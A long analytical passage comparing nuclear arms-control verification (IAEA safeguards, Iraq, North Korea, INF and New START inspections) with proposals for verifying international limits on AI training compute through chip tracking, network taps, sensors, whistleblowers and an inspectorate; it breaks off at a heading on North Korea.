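If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and ends with 545 kg, then 5 kg is unaccounted for. In a store of sealed cans, the unaccounted amount should be zero, and any other result suggests a mistake or a theft. In a processing plant, it is almost never zero, because every measurement has some error and some plutonium sticks inside the pipes.

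The IAEA expects a plant's accounts of its nuclear material to have a standard deviation of about 0.2% of the material at a uranium enrichment plant and 1% at a plant that separates plutonium. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, that would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Even accounts kept honestly would be wrong by more than that in about one year out of three.

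Suppose inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, the usual maximum in IAEA practice. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, they should raise the alarm when more than 132 kg appears to be missing (1.645 × 80 kg). A government that took 8 kg would set off that alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nobody took anything. About 234 kg would have to disappear for the chance of detection to reach 90%, which is enough for 29 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

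More frequent accounting helps somewhat. If the plant accounted for its material every month and the error stayed at 1% of the 667 kg handled each month, the error would be 6.7 kg, and inspectors would have about a one-in-three chance of noticing 8 kg taken in a single month. But twelve tests a year would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years when nothing was taken. A government could also spread the 8 kg over a year by taking two-thirds of a kilogram each month. And if a scale always read slightly high, its errors would add up instead of cancelling out.

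At such plants the IAEA therefore depends heavily on cameras, seals and instruments that monitor tanks and exits continuously. These can make it hard to steal material undetected, even when the accounts can't rule out a loss.

Counting chips under an AI agreement would be more like inspecting the store, since a chip with a serial number is either in its rack or missing. Adding up the operations each data centre had performed would be more like inspecting the plutonium plant, because a small percentage error in a very large total could hide a forbidden training run.

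### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors went about twice a year to Tuwaitha, its main nuclear centre, to check the fuel for its research reactors, and they found the declared fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was spending heavily on a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings on the same site. One of its methods used giant magnets to separate the isotopes. Few foreign analysts were looking for this method because the United States had used it during the Second World War and then given it up.

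The IAEA had authority over undeclared material, because a comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, declared or not, and allows special inspections at places beyond those routinely inspected. In practice, the IAEA had checked only the material that governments declared.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its programme and admit inspectors to any site. That June, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying the magnetic equipment away from a military base. In September, a team found documents on bomb design in Baghdad. When the team refused to hand them back, Iraqi forces held it in a car park for four days.

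After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also started a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and build a single bomb before inspectors found out. American bombing ended the attempt. Inspections every six months were too infrequent for material that a government could convert within weeks.

American intelligence did no better than the IAEA. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) points out that Iraq hid the extent and progress of its nuclear work from Washington before the war. Even with inspectors in the country after the war, Iraq concealed parts of that work and most of its biological weapons programme for years. They came to light after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

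### A false declaration and a true one

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces in the plant for traces.

The laboratories could date the separation because plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of 14.35 years. Separating plutonium from used fuel removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. About 4.7% of the plutonium-241 has decayed after one year, 9.2% after two and 13.5% after three. Samples from a single separation should give a single date, but the North Korean samples indicated separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The composition of the plutonium also didn't match the waste that had supposedly come from the same operation.

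These results showed that the declaration was false, but not whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. To find out, the IAEA asked to inspect two sites where it suspected North Korea had stored undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and the dispute became a crisis over its membership of the treaty.

South Africa had to convince others that it had told the truth about its nuclear weapons. It built six bombs in secret, dismantled them, and joined the NPT in July 1991, but President F. W. de Klerk admitted to the programme only in March 1993. Inspectors then had to establish that no bomb or bomb material remained hidden, which meant reconstructing everything an enrichment plant had produced over more than a decade.

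The government let inspectors see any place connected with the programme, interview its staff and examine the operating records. The inspectors also watched workers make the test shafts in the Kalahari Desert unusable. At first the uranium accounts did not balance, but further study of the records reduced the discrepancy. The IAEA reported that it had found no sign that the declaration was incomplete. Even with this much cooperation, the agency had to use judgement, because a long-running plant's accounts are never exact.

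### What the Additional Protocol added

The discoveries in Iraq changed what the IAEA was trying to verify. Until then it had mostly checked whether a state's declaration was correct. In 1993 it began a reform, Programme 93+2, to get better at judging whether a declaration was also complete. Its existing authority allowed some of the changes, such as taking swabs in places inspectors could already visit. Others needed each state's consent, and in 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement for this purpose, the Additional Protocol.

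A state that accepts the protocol reports on its whole nuclear industry, beginning with its uranium mines. It also declares exports of specialised goods such as very pure graphite, factories that make centrifuge parts, and research on enrichment, even if the research involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can also ask to see other places to settle a question or collect samples. The host may cover sensitive equipment and keep inspectors away from certain areas, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question.

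Inspectors used these rights in 2019 and 2020 to take samples at three undeclared locations in Iran, and they found man-made uranium particles at each, the IAEA's director general told its board in 2025. The particles showed that someone had handled processed uranium there but not why, and the agency spent years asking Iran to explain them.

The same tools would have made Iraq's 1980s programme much harder to hide, because enrichment spreads particles that are difficult to clean up. But joining the protocol is voluntary, and a government with a secret programme has good reason to stay out. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, calls the protocol indispensable for detecting undeclared work and treats the two agreements together as the current standard under the NPT.

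The results for 2025 show how much the protocol matters. According to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian report on the IAEA's annual statement, 182 of the 190 states under safeguards had comprehensive agreements, and 138 of those also had the protocol in force. For 75 of the 138, the agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For the other 63, it reached that conclusion only for declared material, because it had not finished checking for undeclared nuclear activity. It drew the same narrower conclusion for 32 states without the protocol.

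The IAEA drew no conclusion for 11 states with little or no nuclear material because they still used an old form of agreement that suspends most inspections. The agency had decided it could no longer judge compliance on that basis. Three more NPT members had never brought a safeguards agreement into force. The five nuclear-weapon states admit inspectors voluntarily, and only to facilities they have offered for inspection.

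### The size of the inspectorate

The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025 at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, or about two per location. It took almost 1,000 samples, ran nearly 1,400 cameras, bought more than 2,800 satellite images and checked over 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The year before, the IAEA reported slightly more verifications at slightly fewer locations.

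In recent years, the IAEA's safeguards department has had a small staff of roughly 900, including a few hundred inspectors, and a regular budget of around €150 million a year. That comes to a little over €100,000 for each location under safeguards. A frontier data centre costs many thousands of times that amount to build, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to an AI inspectorate of similar size.

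War and politics have restricted inspectors more than their budget has. The IAEA stopped all field work in Iran in February 2026 because of the fighting, and by early June it had returned only to the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2026).

### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman, whose work on superpower collusion helps explain the NPT, argue that even a government that intends to comply may have good reason to refuse inspectors. An inspector who is close enough to see that a base holds no forbidden weapons can also see how to attack it. In their mathematical model, one state might arm secretly while the other monitors it. An agreement can work only if inspection is likely enough to catch cheating and does not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack or build up its own forces.

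Suppose a government would gain 6 by arming in secret and lose 4 if inspectors caught it. If p is the chance of detection, cheating is worth 6(1 − p) − 4p, or 6 − 10p, so the government should expect to lose by cheating once p exceeds 60%. If the agreement is worth 3 to the inspecting side, and attacking with the help of what its inspectors have learned would be worth 4p, the inspecting side will keep to the agreement as long as p is below 75%. Any chance of detection between 60% and 75% will therefore work. But if the sites contain more secrets and an attack would be worth 6p, the inspected side is safe only if p is below 50%. No level of inspection then satisfies both sides, although both would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

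In Coe and Vaynman's model, two rivals could always reach an arms control agreement if inspections revealed nothing except compliance. However strong the temptation to cheat, they could increase inspection until cheating was sure to fail. The obstacle to arms control in the model is therefore what else inspectors would see, not distrust alone.

In the model, inspectors sometimes miss cheating but never accuse an innocent state. Real inspectors do raise false alarms, as the plutonium accounts show, and more monitoring can produce more of them.

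Iraq after 1991 is their most striking example. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein while demanding ever more thorough inspections. The CIA placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. The organisation that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam, so any inspector who investigated one learned about the other. Iraq obstructed visits mostly at his palaces and that organisation's offices. American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, but investigators found after the 2003 invasion that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

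Coe and Vaynman also claim that without this conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. This is harder to believe, because the United States invaded even after Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002. The invasion began less than two weeks after the head of the IAEA reported in March 2003 that there was no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The US government either did not trust the inspections or wanted more than disarmament. Iraq had also planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, so a deal would have needed inspections that continued for many years.

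The secrets that inspections could expose are sometimes weaknesses. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. Its navy minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it. A company behind in the AI race might want to keep inspectors out for a similar reason.

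Coe and Vaynman study cases that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, and they infer that the trade-off explains a substantial share of all failures to control arms. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that this was a serious obstacle in several large arms races, because it doesn't show how many of those races would have stopped without the trade-off.

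### How the INF Treaty made inspection acceptable

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how careful design can reduce the problem. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites could count the large silos covered by earlier agreements, but the INF missiles travelled on trucks that could move at night, so both governments needed inspectors on the ground.

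In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections anywhere and at any time. Soviet leaders refused because they believed the Americans wanted to learn the strengths and weaknesses of other Soviet weapons. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same access to American stealth technology and factories, and concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal.

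The second round produced a narrower plan, under which each side could station inspectors permanently at one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah. The Votkinsk factory also made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so American inspectors used a sensor at the gate to distinguish the two without revealing the missile's technical details. Both governments knew the system could miss some violations, but they accepted it because a hidden force large enough to matter would probably still have been discovered.

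Soviet attitudes changed too. The political leadership concluded that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that exposing these would embarrass the army without weakening it. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985, between the two rounds. Vaynman gives such changes more weight in her later work. Her 2026 book argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. Better inspection procedures and a new leader both preceded the treaty, and this one case can't show which mattered more.

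The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty by 1991, with inspectors from the other side watching. Inspections continued for another ten years and then stopped, as the treaty provided. More than a decade after they ended, the United States accused Russia of developing a forbidden cruise missile, and it left the treaty in 2019. At the time of the accusation, American inspectors were still visiting Russian missile bases under New START, but that treaty covered only long-range weapons.

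### New START's inspections and their end

New START, the 2010 treaty that capped deployed strategic warheads, used a similar approach. Each side gave the other a list of its missiles, bombers and launchers, with a serial number for each, and reported when it moved them. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons.

The inspecting team named a base shortly before it travelled there and chose a missile to examine after it arrived. The host removed the nose cone and covered the warheads so the team could count them without seeing their design. If the host said an object was not a warhead, the team could check the claim with a radiation detector.

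A few random checks did a good deal to deter cheating. Suppose a government secretly put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles, and the other side examined ten missiles a year chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one violation would be 65% in the first year (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 96% after three years. Large-scale cheating would have been very risky, even though inspectors never saw a warhead uncovered and examined only a small part of the force.

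The inspections ended before the treaty did. The two governments suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In early 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, the most it allowed. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that they attached no conditions, although some experts had wanted a shorter extension tied to talks on other weapons. Russia refused to let inspectors return in August 2022, during its war in Ukraine. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes how Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures in February 2023, though it said it would still respect the numerical limits.

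In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for one more year if the United States did the same, but his offer would not have brought the inspectors back. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement, leaving each government to rely on its own intelligence. Governments can still use satellites to count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads on each missile.

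## What could be checked in AI development

Satellites alone could not check a limit on AI training, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its computers are doing. Governments would also need access to the chips or to the people who work with them. Researchers have proposed many ways to provide that access since 2023, but engineers have not yet built most of the technical ones in a form that would withstand a government determined to cheat.

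### Chips as the counterpart of fissile material

The IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium because obtaining them in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds that both are fairly rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Most proposals for checking AI development focus on chips because inspectors can count them, unlike data and algorithms.

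Few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), one Taiwanese company, TSMC, produces almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only three firms make that memory. Inspectors at a handful of plants could therefore record every new AI chip before it left the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think no government could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex to hide.

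Chips are harder to control than nuclear material in several ways. They emit no radiation, leave no particles for inspectors to find, and are much more widely used. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, contrast them with the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use. Nuclear material is a closer match because it also has a civilian use, in power stations, but the IAEA has only about 1,400 places to visit.

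A training run also doesn't use up the chips, whereas a government that makes a bomb from 8 kg of declared plutonium has that much less in its stock. A developer that misuses declared chips still has all of them afterwards, along with a set of weights that may fit on a portable drive. Inspectors would therefore have to check what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

Even a perfect record of that work would not show whether the resulting model was dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently. Researchers can partly interpret what happens inside a neural network, but not well enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. A compute limit would avoid this problem because checking it would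 not require interpreting the model.

### How many chips would matter

The AI counterpart of a significant quantity is the number of chips that could complete a forbidden training run before anyone noticed. Take a run of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, less than half its theoretical maximum. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the run needs

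10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips.

At 1.4 kW for each chip, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the cluster would draw about 45 MW.

If a developer had removed those chips from a declared stock of one million, 3.2% of the stock would be missing. Inspectors who looked for n randomly chosen chips from the declared stock would have a probability of about 0.968ⁿ of finding them all, which falls below 10% at n = 71. Looking for 71 serial numbers out of a million would therefore meet the IAEA's 90% standard. The table repeats the calculation for smaller runs.

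| Size of forbidden run | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Chips to check per million declared, for a 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 45 MW | 71 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | About 715 |
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 | 0.45 MW | About 7,100 |

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training at the level shown in the bottom row. Checking looks manageable even at that level, since the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025.

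The number of chips needed depends on how long the developer is willing to wait, unlike the 8 kg of plutonium. Spread over a year, the run of 10²⁶ operations needs only about 7,900 chips and 11 MW. A treaty might therefore define its significant quantity in chip-days, about 2.9 million for a run of this size. Inspectors would also need to visit often. If they took an inventory once a year, as they do at many nuclear plants, a developer could finish a 90-day run and return the chips before the next visit.

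### Chips that nobody declared

Random checks of declared chips would miss a secret data centre, just as IAEA inspections missed Iraq's secret enrichment programme. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to become unworkable first as the compute needed for a violation falls. The eight proposals they compare focus more on monitoring chips whose location is already known.

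Their figures for existing chips come from Epoch AI. Of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, it had identified the buildings that held about 3 million and the companies that owned 15.7 million. It attributed 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Most of the 4.5 million are probably in ordinary commercial use, and governments could trace more of them than researchers who rely on public sources. But hiding 0.7% of them would be enough for the run of 10²⁶ operations.

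According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. A single 45 MW site would be visible, but a cluster drawing less than half a megawatt could look like any other commercial building.

Inspectors might need to search for hidden chips only once. If they recorded every new chip at the factory and tracked it to a monitored data centre, the only hidden chips would be those that existed when the agreement began, and these would wear out. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global registry of chips, a record of each change of custody and identity checks on buyers to make a pause in AI development enforceable. They acknowledge that some of the hardware this would require is not ready.

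America's export controls have shown how hard it is to track even new chips. In July 2025 the Trump administration recommended exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips but did not settle the method or cost, according to TimesLIVE's *Trump administration recommends location verification for AI chips* (2025). The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) cites reports that the Commerce Department had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips had also reached overseas data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

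The November 2026 chip rule requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users. Proposals to have the Commerce Department track the chips themselves were still before the Senate, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that ways of verifying a treaty could be tried out in export enforcement before any treaty existed. An auditor could direct a live video tour of a data centre to confirm that the chips were where their owner claimed, or examine how much computing power a cloud company had supplied to each customer. The paper rates the video tours as relatively established and the customer audits as new. But a system that the United States designed to keep chips from China would have to give China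 equal rights before it could verify a treaty between the two countries.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed design for checking activities that use thousands of chips for several months. The working paper, which draws on published research and 18 interviews with experts, identifies four ways to cheat. A government could lie about what a declared training run involved, describe the run truthfully and hope nobody noticed that it broke the rules, do undeclared work on declared chips, or use undeclared chips. A government planning to cheat would sensibly choose the method that inspectors were least likely to catch. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching each of the first three methods but only a 20% chance of finding undeclared chips, the whole system would be little better than 20% effective.

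Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks, each of which could in principle address all four kinds of cheating. The first uses security features inside AI chips. "Secure boot" ensures that a chip runs only approved system software. "Confidential computing" lets two parties put encrypted data into a program they have both read, and the chip issues a signed result without showing either party the other's data. Together, these features could certify that a particular model came from particular code and data. Inspectors would see exactly what the chips had done, and the company would reveal very little if the hardware worked as intended.

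Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of confidential computing, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests confidentially. The pilot didn't show whether the technology could withstand a hostile government, and Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips could. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Engineers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after a chip is made, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

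The second layer is network taps, separate devices that record a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Analysts would compare this traffic with the work the developer had declared. A mismatch could reveal a false declaration or a large secret job on a known cluster. The traffic may contain trade secrets, and a tap could be used for spying, so both sides would have to approve the design and take apart randomly chosen taps. Companies could add some taps to existing data centres, but the most thorough taps would require changes to proprietary equipment next to the chips.

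A simpler device could monitor only the connection between a data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record evidence of all the traffic over this connection. Inspectors could use these records to test a developer's claims about a known cluster, but the method isn't meant to find hidden ones.

In the third layer, sensors measure physical signs of activity such as power use and temperature. If a data centre used much more power than its declared work required, inspectors would suspect undeclared work. They could also rerun random parts of a declared training run on chips they trusted to check whether the results roughly matched. Inspectors would learn little from power readings alone, but for the reruns they would need the developer's code, data and intermediate models. Sensors would be easier to secure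 than features inside the chips, though researchers still have to work out how to infer computation from sensor readings.

A 5% uncertainty in the readings from a million chips equals the output of 50,000 chips, which is more than enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations.

The fourth layer relies on whistleblowers. Employees could confidentially read some of their employer's declarations and meet inspectors regularly in person, and a programme could offer them anonymity or rewards for reporting violations. Whistleblowers could expose any form of cheating, including a secret data centre, and governments could set up this layer quickly. Companies would risk employees disclosing more than the agreement required, so Baker and colleagues would limit what employees could report.

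OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would do so, compared with 26% for a team of 30. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a government could choose loyal staff and watch them all. Automation may also reduce the number of people a project needs.

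The fifth layer is interviews. Inspectors would ask many employees the same narrow questions and look for inconsistencies. This requires no new technology, but it works less well if employees lie convincingly, and a careless question could lead someone to reveal a trade secret. More reliable lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

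The sixth layer is national intelligence, including spies, intercepted communications and hacking. Countries already use it, and it does not require the other side's permission. It can expose far more than an agreement requires, and other countries may be unable to check the evidence. A country with weak intelligence services might have to trust the United States and China to watch each other out of self-interest.

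Several layers of verification would be much stronger than one, provided they didn't fail for the same reason. Six independent layers, each with a 40% chance of detecting a violation, would together detect it 95% of the time. The three that rely on people and intelligence would detect it 78% of the time if they were independent. But a small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat all three, and if they always failed together, the chance of detection would be only 40%. These three layers are the closest to being ready, so an early agreement would have less protection than the same number of independent layers would provide.

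### How soon the tools could be ready

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from the University of Oxford, assesses which agreements governments could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
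| Share AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A compute threshold belongs in the fifth row. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting is closest to the last row. Harack and colleagues see the poorest prospects there, because armed forces would have to reveal how mobile, secret systems work.

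One proposal for data centres is to check a developer's work after the fact. As the chips run, hardware inside them or in the network produces "cryptographic commitments", short codes that can later be used to check that data is unchanged but don't reveal it. The developer later sends the data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that the parties have built and secured together. Computers there check that the data matches the codes, test whether the work complied with the rules, and release only the result.

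Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in perhaps several months. New features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and customers would have to replace their old ones. The researchers expect a complete system for data centres to be possible within a few years, but the cost of the version that relies on network hardware remains an open question.

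The estimate of several months seems more plausible for a simple device than for a whole system. Baker and colleagues list unsolved problems in analysing the data such devices would collect, and they think precise monitoring might require making and installing millions of devices, one for every AI chip. Fewer devices would suffice if governments accepted larger errors.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as "currently deployable", but notes that inspections require many people and cannot monitor chips continuously. It cites earlier work which found that the most demanding audits, combining surprise visits, hardware tests and continuous checks for deception, are not yet feasible. Inspectors could therefore count a cooperative country's chips today, but could not reliably determine what those chips had computed.

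The five-year estimate depends on serious effort, and early spending fell well short of that. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on one family of monitoring devices, and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related hardware. The IAEA's annual safeguards budget is more than ten times these grants combined, although the agency has been refining its methods for decades.

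### Smaller sites, cheaper training and secrets

One objection to all these plans is that developers can train a model across many smaller data centres. Split evenly among ten sites, the 45 MW cluster would draw 4.5 MW at each, below the size that satellites reliably detect. Harack and colleagues assume that distributed training will soon lose little efficiency, so they designed their system to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Baker and colleagues add that whistleblowers could still expose such a project, because more sites would mean more staff, and so could custody records, because the developer would have to get the chips from somewhere. This is a good answer for new chips that inspectors have tracked from the factory, but a weaker one for the millions already sold. If training on ordinary consumer devices became practical, these methods would miss it unless someone involved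 reported it.

Efficiency gains are a harder problem because they erode fixed thresholds and also reduce the number of chips a violation requires. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a given capability out of reach indefinitely. They see verification as a way to supervise the newest models while governments prepare defences against abilities that will later spread. Limits on chip production could buy more time, at considerable cost. Buying time makes sense for dangers that defences can reduce, such as cyberattacks. It offers much less against a superintelligence that nobody can control, which is the danger the Scher draft is meant to prevent.

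Developers also use a growing share of their chips to run models instead of training them. A rule limited to training would miss this work, and a developer could claim that a secret training run was customer traffic. The design by Baker and colleagues covers both training and running models. Inspectors could take a random sample of a model's recorded answers and check whether the declared model gives the same answers to the same questions. But a model's answers to the same question can vary, and developers would have to store customers' conversations for the check. A dangerous use of a model might also need too few chips for sensors to detect, in which case only the security features inside chips and the network taps might reveal it.

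Transparency conflicts with commercial secrecy in AI, much as it conflicted with security in nuclear inspections. The neutral data centre is meant to resolve this conflict by releasing very little information. If it released only a pass or fail for each of 10,000 tests a year, 10,000 bits would leave the building annually, while a model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion bits. Inspectors would need to see more to follow up an odd result. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI system might eventually do this work, since the parties could erase its memory afterwards, but they don't know when one will be reliable enough.

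This answer to the secrecy problem is strong in theory, but it depends on the hardware being secure. A company that feared the theft of its weights would have good reason to wait for proof of that security. Harack and colleagues also advise governments not to put AI data centres next to sensitive military equipment, so that a later visit would reveal less. Governments can follow that advice now, and it will become more expensive to follow as more data centres are built near such equipment.

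### A monitoring network and an inspectorate

The devices would also need someone to run them. For their June 2026 proposal, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. It covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other in 95% of cases. Treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors about ten times as often as two-party treaties did. Those institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

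Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude from these patterns that a treaty with many members would need a new organisation. Its main tool would be a Global AI Monitoring Network, which would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud service use, along with measurements volunteered by companies. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when the network detected something unusual or a member requested a visit.

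One original proposal is that an unusual pattern of computing should automatically trigger an inspection. Under existing treaties, one state normally has to accuse another before a special inspection takes place, and few are willing to accuse a country with a powerful protector. An automatic trigger would start an inspection without any government having to make an accusation.

The network would also produce false alarms. If it checked 1,000 data centres every month and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would raise 120 false alarms a year. With only one real violation a year, more than 99% of the alarms would be mistaken, and governments might soon stop taking them seriously. Baker and colleagues would first request clarification and investigate more closely only if the answer was unsatisfactory. An automatic trigger would be more credible if it followed the same order and sent inspectors only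 if doubt remained.

The new organisation would also struggle to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The organisation would have to keep revising its inspection methods, because AI changes substantially every 6 to 24 months.

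The data on treaties show what governments have chosen, not what worked best. If the first agreement were between only the United States and China, the data suggest that they would inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. An international inspectorate could follow when other countries joined.

### Whether the problem has come down to nuclear difficulty

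In 2023 Baker argued that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable obstacles to verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than obstacles that governments had already overcome in nuclear arms control. His claim applied to rules on training AI with large numbers of specialised chips, with compliance checked by mechanisms built into the chips. Companies and governments might object to disclosing where their data centres are, for example, but nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and the superpowers told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. He roughly calculated that inspecting the data centres would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards, or less.

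Under Baker's two conditions, engineers had to develop secure, private and affordable ways to check what chips had done, and governments had to set up a limited verification system that they could expand quickly when they had the political will.

The first condition remains unmet. Baker's original argument relied on mechanisms inside the chips, but two years later he and his colleagues judged that the security features in current and forthcoming chips were unlikely to be robust. They now consider external devices easier to secure, but these still need development and testing. The British pilot and the newer designs are progress towards the condition, but none has been shown to produce results that rival governments could trust.

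Governments have done even less about the second. The AI dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 give neither side a right to enter the other's data centres. The American rule on end users provides some of the information a treaty would need, but the United States imposed the rule on other governments.

Nuclear history gives some support to Baker's advice to start small. He found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each type: inspections under the Additional Protocol, the later American and Soviet arms treaties, and the sensors that detect nuclear tests. Few governments are known to have attempted a serious violation under these systems, so the record is weaker evidence of their effectiveness than it seems. But each system followed a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers inspected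 medium-range missiles before they opened their long-range forces to inspection. The United States and China could begin by exchanging lists of data centres above 10 MW, which each could check by satellite without admitting inspectors.

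## Violation, enforcement and withdrawal

Neither the NPT nor the Outer Space Treaty sets a penalty for a violation. Inspectors who find a broken seal or a secret laboratory can only report it. For enforcement, the NPT depends on outside bodies, the IAEA's Board of Governors and the UN Security Council, whose member governments have their own interests. North Korea and Iran have been the hardest cases for this arrangement.

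### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes it to the Board, a group of 35 governments. If the Board finds that a state has not complied, it calls on the state to correct the problem and informs the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also report a state if the agency cannot verify that all nuclear material is accounted for, so it doesn't have to prove that anyone is building a bomb. The Board's own penalties are mild. It can suspend technical help, ask for the return of material the agency supplied, and suspend a member's privileges.

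Only the Security Council can authorise force or order all countries to impose sanctions. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the five permanent members, which are also the NPT's recognised nuclear-weapon states. Each of them can therefore block a resolution against itself or a friendly country. An AI agreement enforced in the same way would be even weaker, because the United States and China, the two countries it would most need to restrain, both have a veto.

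### North Korea's two withdrawals

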